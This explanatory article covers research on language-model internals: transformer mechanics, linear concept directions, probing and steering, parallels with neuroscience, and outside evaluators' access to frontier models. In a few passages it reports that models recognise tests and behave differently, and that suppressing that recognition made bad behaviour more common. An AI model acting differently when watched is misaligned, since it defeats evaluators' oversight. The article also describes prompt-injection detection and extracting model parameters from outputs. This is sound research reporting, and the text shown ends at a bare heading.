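# Model-internals research: reading and editing the internal states of running neural networks

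## What is inside a running model, and what counts as studying it

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by simple arithmetic, using a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce a continuation of it. Most people who use or test a language model see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Model-internals researchers also record the numbers the network computes in between, look for patterns in them, and change some of them to see what else changes.

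Developers choose a network's general design, but nobody writes the procedure by which it answers a question. Training gradually adjusts the network's numbers, over an enormous quantity of examples, to improve its output. Neel Nanda, who runs a team on this subject at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers can inspect every number but "just don't know what any of it means."

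### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its workings are easiest to follow on a particular text:

> I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) generated texts like this one by putting different adjectives and verbs into a template, to study how models handle praise and complaint. A competent model continues this text with "great" or a similar word. If the adjective and verb are changed to "horrible" and "hated", it continues with a word like "terrible".

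The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model has a table, called the embedding matrix, with one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up each token's vector, which turns the text into a sequence of vectors. The token "incredible" gets the same vector in every sentence. Older models also add a vector for the token's position at this stage, while newer ones encode position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026).

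From here on each token position has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. A block takes the running vector as input (it "reads" from the stream, in the field's idiom) and adds its output to that vector (it "writes"). If x is the vector on entering a layer, then

x′ = x + attention(x)

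x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Like many accounts, these equations leave out a rescaling before each block, which keeps the numbers in a workable range.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. One pair of its matrices compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions and gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Another pair determines what the head copies from those positions into the current stream. Tigges and colleagues traced this movement for the film template in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and found nine heads responsible for it. Some carried information from the adjective and the verb straight to the final "is", where the model produces its answer. Others wrote it to the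 second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own, where heads in later layers read it.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to every entry (for instance, one that sets negative values to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the network's neurons.

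After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next one.

Since blocks only add to the vector, the last vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the blocks have added. If the last rescaling is treated as a constant, the score for "great" therefore splits into one contribution from each head, one from each feed-forward block and one from the embedding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The split covers only direct contributions, so a head whose output matters because a later block uses it may get a share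 near zero.

One large model that anyone can download, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), has 61 layers, a vector length of 7,168, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 1.6 trillion trained numbers. Its residual stream has four vectors per position instead of the standard one. Each layer mixes the four, feeds a weighted combination of them to the block and spreads the block's output back over them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) write in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. The team trained a small four-stream model and zeroed its streams two at a time. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 84% of the damage to the predictions on average, and restoring the second undid 59%. Applying a method to only one of the four streams would give different answers depending on the stream.

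### Weights, activations and hooks

The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. The vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for every input. Changing "incredible" to "horrible" changes the activations at that position and at every later one, but none of the weights. In some designs, the input also determines which weights the model uses. The large model in *DeepSeek-V4* uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for any one token. The activations in its residual stream, counted after each of its 61 layers, total about 1.75 million numbers per token.

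Software normally discards activations once the run no longer needs them, but a small addition to the code can save them. Much research code uses PyTorch, a programming library in which each part of a network is a separate module. PyTorch lets a user attach a function, called a forward hook, to any module. If the hook is on layer 20, PyTorch calls the function when the run reaches that point and passes it the layer's input and output. A hook that stores a copy and returns nothing leaves the run unchanged. If the hook returns its own array, layer 21 receives that array in place of the real output, and the run continues from there. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, call these two uses passive and active programming. Hooks for reading are usually attached to the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper about monitoring activations in live services, calls the standard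 site.

Several libraries save researchers from writing hooks by hand, but each involves a compromise. TransformerLens rewrites every supported model in a uniform style, with the same name for the same part. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, objects that this takes manual work for each new architecture and that the rewritten model's numbers do not quite match the original's. NNsight works on the original code, so the model's behaviour is unchanged, but the names of parts still vary between models. Dumas built a wrapper that renames the parts automatically across 16 families of models.

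Reading or altering a model's internal states is harder in commercial services, because their engines gain much of their speed from fixed, pre-recorded sequences of operations that ordinary hooks interrupt. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) judges TransformerLens unsuitable for production because it depends on its own version of the model. The plug-in by Ko and colleagues avoids the interruption by building the copying or altering into the recorded sequence. One of its configuration files lists 41 attention heads, by layer and number, in an 8-billion-parameter IBM model. The plug-in saves what it needs to recompute where those heads attend, and low attention to the operator's instructions serves as a warning that somebody has planted rival instructions in the input.

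### Concepts as directions

A researcher can't interpret a list of 7,168 numbers without some way to connect it to a meaning. Most of the field works from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the concept applies.

For example, suppose a toy model's state has only three numbers, and that a positive film review gives the state (4, 1, 3) and a negative one gives (1, 1, −1). Subtracting the negative state from the positive one gives (3, 0, 4), which has length √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by this length gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Moving five units along u from the negative state leads to the positive one. The middle number is the same for both reviews, so u has a zero there. Suppose also that the model's output score, perhaps for the word "great", is the first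 number plus the third. The positive review then scores 7 and the negative one 0.

In a real model, one pair of reviews would not be enough to isolate sentiment, because any two texts also differ in other ways. Tigges and colleagues took the average activation over many positive adjectives and subtracted the average over negative ones, in GPT-2 and the Pythia family of models, all small by present standards. They also tried four other ways of finding a direction, and the results largely agreed. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from a trained classifier, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For a random direction, the similarity was about 0.005.

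The researchers then tested whether the model relies on the direction, since agreement among methods does not show this. They took pairs of phrases from real film reviews, one positive and one negative, and swapped the two runs' values along the direction. Swapping along the difference of averages reversed the model's verdict 17% of the time. A direction trained specifically to have this effect reversed it 53.5% of the time, and a random direction less than 1%. Sentiment in these models therefore lies partly along the simple direction, but the models also use a good deal of information that it misses.

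The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it by giving each concept its own vector and treating the network's state as the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. (Networks may hold more of these vectors than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.) In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The evidence goes against the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that only some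 features are directions and this one isn't.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to make the claim about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named place in it and on a stated set of texts. Such details can change the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers on the activations told black pieces from white with 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained them to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The information had been in a linear form all along, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than color. Lee and colleagues also distinguish information that is present in an activation, which a classifier can establish, from information that the rest of the network uses, which only an intervention can establish. The existing proofs that language models should form linear directions apply to the last layer,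 but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has closed this gap between theory and experiment.

"Direction" also covers two different kinds of object, as Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026). One is a displacement, which is the change from one state to another, such as (3, 0, 4) in the toy model. A vector that a researcher adds to activations to change behaviour is a displacement. The other is a readout, which is a set of weights by which the state is multiplied to produce a score, such as (1, 0, 1) in the toy model or the weights of a classifier. If we double the first number in every state and halve the weight on it, every score stays the same, so nothing of substance has changed. But the displacement becomes (6, 0, 4), the readout becomes (0.5, 0, 1), and the angle between them changes. Treating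 the two as the same direction therefore requires an assumption about scale that papers seldom state.

### What counts as studying internals

The commonest name for this kind of work is mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda described to 80,000 Hours as "using the internals of a model to understand it". Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term around 2020 for his analyses of how neurons in image networks connect. He wanted to set them apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Usage has drifted since, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses:

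- narrow technical: research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network gets from input to output, at the level of its intermediate states
- broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations
- narrow cultural: research from the community that formed around Olah's programme, many of whose members came from AI safety
- broad cultural: all research on interpreting AI, and language models especially

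The cultural senses describe groups of people, so they cannot be used to decide whether a given experiment belongs. Model-internals research corresponds to the broad technical sense, but also includes work that alters activations or weights for a practical purpose without explaining anything.

The narrow technical sense requires much more. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) borrow a definition from the literature on causation, in which a mechanism is a causal chain from an initial cause to a final effect. They observe that researchers in the field do not enforce this definition. They consider sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few recognisable parts, correlational, because a part that becomes active on certain texts may have no effect on the output.

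Saphra and Wiegreffe use an example to show how much a complete chain would require. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" with the help of induction heads, which are attention heads that attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". Induction heads are among the field's best-known findings, but they cover one link in the chain. A full account would also explain how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier tokens produces the prediction "B". The strict definition is therefore a useful standard for explanations, but it is too narrow to define the field because it would exclude most of what researchers do with activations.

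A more practical test is whether a study needs the model's weights or activations, or could be done with only its inputs and outputs. Most studies are easy to classify this way, but a few are harder.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output, so reading it requires no access to internals, however much it may reveal. The model's computation may not have followed the written steps. Research that compares the text with the activations behind it is part of the field.

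Output probabilities are more debatable. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) counts reports of token probabilities among white-box methods, meaning those that use access to a model's internals. This view has some basis, since the scores are computed directly from the final state. But a single score reveals little about that state. In the toy model, a score of 7 fits the states (4, 1, 3) and (0, 50, 7) equally well, because the middle number doesn't affect the output. A company can also give customers probabilities without disclosing any weights or activations, so it seems better to treat them as a more detailed kind of output.

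The test is hardest to apply to gradient-based input attribution. This method works backwards through the entire network to calculate how much the score for an output word would change if each input embedding changed slightly. The result is a ranking of the input words. Ferrando and colleagues describe another method with the same aim that needs no access to internals. It deletes a word and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Gradient attribution therefore belongs to the field because of the access it requires, not because of its subject, and Olah wanted his term to exclude saliency maps of this sort. Ferrando and colleagues also cite evidence that popular attribution methods contradict one another and can fail to respond to changes in the model, which is a serious fault in an explanation of that model. If a researcher takes the same derivative with respect to an activation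 in a middle layer, the result concerns a part of the network, so the work clearly counts as studying internals.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes a model's weights but doesn't count as studying its internals, and neither does the original training. The person doing it supplies examples of good output and lets an algorithm adjust the weights, without knowing what any particular weight does. Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning does count, as does choosing which weights to change based on what they do.

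Purely behavioural study doesn't count as internals research, but it is still useful. Psychologists learn a great deal about people without recording from their brains, and some safety researchers have urged a similar approach to language models. They recommend spending a lot of time with one model, changing a text to see how the predictions shift, working out where the model relies on a crude shortcut, and looking for natural-looking inputs that cause it to make mistakes. None of this requires access to the weights. It also helps internals research, because researchers who know how a model behaves can choose better behaviours to explain and make better guesses about how they arise. Behavioural study is harder when models can recognise a test. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models are already good at this and sometimes act differently as a result, and suggested that researchers might be able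 to detect the recognition in the models' internals.

### The operations, from reading to altering

Zhang and colleagues sort the field's methods into those that locate the parts responsible for a behaviour and those that steer it, while Huang and colleagues use the terms inspecting, steering and editing. Seven operations cover most of the work. Probing, verbalizing and decomposing don't change the run. Ablating, patching and steering change activations while the model runs. The seventh, editing, changes the weights, and the change lasts until someone reverses it.

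- Probe: train a small classifier to predict a property, such as sentiment, from activations.
- Verbalize: use a language model to describe another model's activations in words.
- Decompose: rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.
- Ablate: remove a component or a direction during a run to see what depends on it.
- Patch: copy activations from one run into another to find which of them carry an effect.
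- Steer: add a vector to the activations during a run, or remove one, to change behaviour.
- Edit weights: change selected weights, so that the model computes differently on every later run.

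## How this access compares with what brain scientists have

Several of these operations resemble what neuroscientists do to brains, and people sometimes call the field "model neuroscience". The label is informal and doesn't imply that language models work like brains. The useful comparison is between what researchers can measure and change in each.

Chris Olah drew this comparison in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay on why his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's. At the time he mostly studied image networks, especially InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Some of the advantages he listed apply fully to today's language models, and others apply only in part.

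### Olah's list, and what carries over

The first advantage he lists is that a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network, without noise, on any number of inputs, and can return later to find the same neurons unchanged. This is also true of language models, but they produce a lot of data to store. Saving the residual stream of the large DeepSeek model for a million tokens (several novels) would take about 3.5 terabytes, at two bytes per number. Researchers therefore tend to save only the layers and positions they need.

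The second is that researchers know the connection strengths. Neuroscientists have put great effort into connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which. Olah pointed out that even a complete map would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. In an artificial network, the weights give both. A language model's weights are just as available, but they determine less of its effective wiring, because attention links positions differently for each text and those links exist only while the model runs.

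A third difference is that artificial networks reuse the same units many times. An image network like InceptionV1 applies the same small detector at every place in the picture, so anyone who understands one copy understands them all. Olah estimated that this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. By his count, early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a person to look at them all, against about 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. Transformers also reuse units, since each layer applies the same matrices at every token position. But even GPT-2 small has 36,864 distinct neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and many neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so looking at them one by one is no longer practical.

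The fourth advantage addresses a problem with ordinary recordings. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, or an ear, or fur, or something else that tends to appear in the same pictures. To find out, a researcher starts with an image of random noise and has software adjust the pixels, over and over, to make the neuron more active. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron responds to heads; if only an eye emerges, it probably responds mainly to eyes. (The researcher also has to impose some constraints on the image, which can affect what appears.)

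This advantage carries over worst to language models. Software can brighten a pixel slightly, but it has to change text one whole token at a time. It can adjust the embedding vectors directly instead, but the resulting vectors may not match any token. Researchers therefore often search a large body of text for the passages that most activate a unit, which brings back the confusion between cause and correlation that Olah wanted to avoid.

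The fifth, intervention, applies fully to language models. Olah cited researchers who removed trees and windows from generated images by silencing neurons, and others who stopped a game-playing agent from detecting a particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can use hooks to intervene on any activation in a language model.

Finally, different researchers can study the same network. Two mice of the same species have different neurons, and a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because the electrode has to come out or the animal dies. Anyone who downloads InceptionV1 can look up neuron 447 in layer 4c and find a car detector. Olah and his colleagues had thousands of such "footholds" for further exploration. Open-weight language models offer the same benefit, but outsiders can't obtain the weights of the strongest commercial models.

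Olah noted another advantage, that no animal suffers in the research. He already thought it worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. In 2026 he opened his keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, with a list of his worries about AI. The list included that possibility, according to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026).

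### What neuroscientists can record and map

Brain recording has improved much since Olah's essay, but researchers still have to trade the number of neurons they record against the speed of recording. Electrodes are fast enough to catch the individual electrical impulses neurons use to signal. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes with 1,536 recording channels each and recorded an average of 1,139 neurons at once in mice. When they reduced their data to imitate the standard version of the probe, the average was 285.

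Microscopes can follow far more neurons, usually by detecting the calcium that rushes into a cell when it fires. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes a recording of one million mouse neurons at once. This method takes about two readings per second, according to the review *Multiregion neuronal activity*, whereas an impulse lasts about a millisecond. Sensors that respond directly to voltage are much faster, but their signals are faint. Rockefeller University's *Novel tool gives researchers a better view of brain wiring* describes a platform that uses these sensors to follow almost 200 neurons at up to 2,000 frames per second. Coverage is best in very small animals. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* reports signals from about a quarter of all the neurons in the brain, 200 times a second.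 By comparison, the human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between them, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*.

Wiring maps have advanced as well. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) mapped the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The map includes software predictions of the chemical each neuron uses to signal, which helps determine whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The map comes from a single fly, but where it overlaps with an earlier partial map from another fly, the strong connections largely agree, although a structure involved in learning and memory varies a good deal. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (2025) extended the mapping to a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,691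 neurons. That reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

The landmark study in mammals is *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), which covered about one cubic millimetre of tissue. In 1979 Francis Crick had given the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, and the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something it was "no use asking for". The study came much closer to this than he expected. The researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons over 14 scans. Then they removed the tissue, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices and spent about six months photographing them with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion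 synapses, though people have checked only a subset of the neurons for errors.

The mouse was dead by the time the team had the wiring, so nobody can use the map to pick a neuron and then test it in the same brain. In a language model, a researcher can read the weights, form a guess about one attention head, and test that guess on the same network a minute later.

### Pairing the techniques

The vocabulary of the two fields invites a direct translation, but none of the usual pairs is exact.

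| In brains | In models | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Probe | An electrode takes a measurement. A researcher trains a probe on measurements already taken, so the closer match for an electrode is a hook. |
| Lesion | Ablation | A lesion is usually permanent, and other regions may gradually take over the lost function. An ablation is exact and ends with the run, and the weights don't adapt to it. |
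| Optogenetics (using light to make chosen neurons fire or fall silent) | Steering | Light acts on particular cells. A steering vector usually shifts thousands of numbers at once, and can push them outside their normal range. |
| Wiring map | Weights | A map shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much of what each connection does. The weights are enough to run the network, but attention sets the links between positions anew for every text. |

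Neuroscientists have a counterpart to the probe, called decoding. Chang and colleagues trained mice to lick a water port as it moved along a row of positions, and on some trials the port unexpectedly moved backwards. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of trial using the activity in each brain region, in steps of 2.5 milliseconds. The classifiers succeeded first in the part of the motor cortex that controls the tongue and jaw, which suggests that the decision to change course emerged there. Decoding and probing can both pick up meaningless patterns, a problem neuroscientists learned about when a standard analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

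### The microprocessor experiment

If limited access were the main obstacle in neuroscience, its methods should work well on a system researchers could access fully. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring map, knew the state of every transistor at every moment, and could alter anything. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

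"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tested lesioning, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 made all three games fail. Another 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that the games use differently, but a researcher who didn't know that might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

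Next they looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons tuned to a feature of an image. They found some that were strongly tuned and showed five of them, none of which had a direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some true connections and missed others. When they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some of the components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

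The methods did find real structure, but none of them revealed what an engineering student learns about such a chip: that it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using an arithmetic unit made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because the data were complete and free of noise. Researchers have much the same kind of access to a language model, which should worry anyone who expects full access to produce an understanding of it. The brightness-tuned transistors also illustrate the gap that Lee and colleagues describe between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses.

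Researchers who work on language models can reply that they do much more than record. The Cosyne attendee agreed with Olah that language models are easier to study than brains, noting that a researcher can freeze and reset a model and run orders of magnitude more tests on it than on a mouse. The attendee answered "Maybe?" to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot, after answering "no" for the microprocessor.

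The number of possible experiments can't explain the difference, though, because the simulated chip also allowed any experiment. Jonas and Kording could have gone on to disable transistors in pairs, but there are about 6 million pairs, and the result might only have been a longer list of parts that some game needs. The neurons of GPT-2 small form about 680 million pairs, and each pair could matter on some texts and not on others, so researchers need a way to choose which experiments to run.

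Jonas and Kording thought that experiments isolating a single computation would have helped them understand the chip, for instance by controlling exactly which code it was running when they disabled a transistor. They also wanted analysis methods that search for hierarchical structure, and better theories, since anyone who knew that the chip contained adders could have looked for them.

On the first point, researchers who study language models are in a strong position because they write the input. Tigges and colleagues varied only two words in their film template, so they could trace sentiment through the model step by step. The lesion study never did this for any computation in the chip. The reply is right about experiments like the one Tigges and colleagues ran.

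Interpretability researchers have much less theory to work from than chip engineers, who designed the chip in modules and can name them all. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response to the experiment, objects that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules describes it at all. The same is true of a language model. Jonas and Kording could tell that the Donkey Kong transistor was an illusion because they knew how the chip worked. A language model has no blueprint to check explanations against, so an equally wrong explanation might go undetected for years. Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists first try their methods on artificial systems with known workings, and interpretability researchers can do the same with small networks they have built by hand.

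### Using language models to study the brain

Neuroscientists can also use an artificial network as a stand-in for tissue they can no longer reach. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network trained to predict how the neurons of the mapped mouse responded to videos, so researchers can relate the neurons' function to their wiring. Olah was concerned that an image optimized on such a stand-in may contain something that excites the artificial neurons but has no effect on the real ones.

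Other researchers compare the brain with networks that were not trained on brain data. They give a language model and a person the same story, then measure how well the model's activations predict the person's brain activity. The result is called a "brain score", and many take a high score as a sign that the model works like the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that these scores can mislead, and her main example comes from her own group's research.

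Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in regions of the auditory cortex that process low-level features of speech, even though the models have never received any sound. Toneva's group suspected that word length explained this. Words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters could predict activity in a region that responds to the number of sounds. To test this, the group located the information about word length inside a model and disrupted it. The model could then no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Its earlier success had come from the correlation between spelling and sound, rather than from the model and the brain region doing the same thing.

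Toneva concludes that neuroscientists should treat AI models as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies. (In AI safety research, "model organism" means a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw.) The designers of a traditional computational model of the brain build in the mechanism they want to test. Language models aren't designed around a theory of the brain, so researchers need interpretability tools to find out what a model computes before they can learn anything from its resemblance to a brain.

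The word-length experiment is good evidence for that last step, since the score alone could not have revealed the problem. Toneva says the group caught the error only because scientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A similar coincidence could easily go unnoticed in less familiar regions.

Such organisms might teach neuroscientists something new about the brain, but this is less certain. Toneva proposes "brain-tuning", in which her group further trains a language model on brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook or watching a film. She reports that the tuned models predict brain activity for new people and new stories, using features beyond word length, some of which nobody has identified yet. Researchers could then examine the model's internals to form hypotheses about the auditory cortex, but they would still have to test them on brains. Tuning a large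 model also takes more brain data than a single study usually provides.

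## Who can look inside the most capable models

Almost no one except the companies that built the most capable models has complete access to those models' internal states. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic's staff suppressed the internal signs that a Claude model recognises a test, and found that some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, can't repeat that experiment without that access.

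Customers of a commercial model have black-box access, meaning they can only send text and receive text back. Most outside evaluators get little more, even when a company invites them to test a model before release. White-box access lets evaluators read, and usually change, a model's activations, gradients and weights. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the model's numbers changed slightly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Evaluators are also short of time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

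### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and distinguished three things an outsider might receive: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combined these into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send inputs before release; use versions from earlier in training and versions without safety training; read the raw written reasoning; switch safety filters on and off | Operator's standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, safety measures, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 |
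| 2 | Fine-tune on any data; change how the software picks tokens; see token probabilities and the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests, and the settings and tools it uses in deployment | At least 20 |
| 3 | Read and change activations; use gradients; fine-tune towards any objective; examine the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 |

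An outsider needs level 3 access even to train a probe, because the lower levels don't include activations. This is a little odd, since Charnock and colleagues class viewing activations as "grey-box", their middle category, and only changing them as white-box. Level 2 probably leaves activations out because it describes access that companies have already granted to somebody, which included fine-tuning and token probabilities but not activations. None of the levels lists reading or editing individual weights, so direct weight editing would stay with the developer's staff.

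The team designed the levels to clarify a vague passage in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to levels 1, 2 and 3. They read the minimum as including no access to activations, but warn that following best practice may not always be enough to comply. They think companies can clearly provide level 2 access today, and suggest level 3 for models with a large jump in capabilities or when a release decision depends on the evaluation's result.

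### What developers fear, and what might reassure them

The most serious worry is theft of the weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as a model's design and how they select training data. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators might also misuse a version of the model that has no safety training, or leak the weaknesses they find in its filters. Company staff also have to supervise them, often just before a release.

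A subtler objection is that outsiders could reconstruct parts of a model from the numbers it computes. Token scores can already reveal the length of the model's vectors. The scores are the final state multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as the state has entries. In the large DeepSeek model, each run produces about 128,000 scores from a state of 7,168 numbers. Someone who collected 10,000 complete lists of scores would find only 7,168 independent ones, which matches the vector length. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

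Activations reveal more about a model's weights. If a layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, an outsider with 7,168 independent inputs and the matching outputs could solve for every entry in that matrix. Real layers also apply non-linear functions, which make this much harder, but Charnock and colleagues cite research in which access to activations or gradients helped to recover parameters. A million tokens of residual stream from the DeepSeek model contain about 1.75 trillion numbers, slightly more than the model has weights. This doesn't prove that anyone could calculate the weights from them, but a developer has good reason to refuse an export of that size. It has much less reason to refuse to release one probe score per reply on the same grounds.

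Most of the proposed remedies let evaluators use the model without taking anything sensitive away:

- On-site work: evaluators use the company's computers on its premises, with temporary accounts, logs of everything they do and limits on what they can take out. Charnock and colleagues point to inspections in finance and medicine that already work this way.
- Confidential computing: special hardware isolates a program and its data in a "secure enclave", which even the machine's owner can't look into. The company could then keep its weights secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator could keep the tests secret from the company. Current versions need all parties to be online at once, and such tools would have to become more efficient for very large models.
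- Restricted interfaces: the weights stay on the company's servers, and evaluators send requests for particular analyses. The company could return only a result, such as a probe's score, and keep the activations.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards like these can probably reduce the risks enough, and they also propose ordinary legal measures such as confidentiality agreements. Restricted interfaces seem most practical for tests that evaluators have already designed. They suit exploratory research less well, because a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for needs to see the raw numbers. Evaluators would also have to trust that the company ran the requested analysis on the right model. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, could eventually help with that.

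### Working on open models

Researchers who have no arrangement with a developer can download an open-weight model and do whatever they like with it, but they need suitable hardware. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion weights. The smaller two each ran on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger two each needed two processors, or three for one set of texts. These are modest requirements for a university. The large DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 20 such processors, and processing text would require additional memory.

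The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US research service, lowers this barrier by running large open-weight models for researchers on its own machines. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, the library that works on a model's original code, and sends it to the service. NDIF runs the model with the requested recordings or changes and returns the values the researcher asked to save. A company could offer a similar interface to a closed model, with tighter limits on what it returns.

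Neither route gives access to the strongest commercial models. The four models that Goyal and colleagues used came out between September 2024 and March 2025, so all were at least 20 months old when the study appeared. Results from such models may not hold for newer ones, and even these four differ from one another on some points.

Some open projects release their training data, which most evaluators of closed models don't get. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes its data and training code as well as its weights. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, had used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test ways to fix it. An outsider with only the weights could detect the behaviour but couldn't find the examples that caused it.

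### How much access an audit needs

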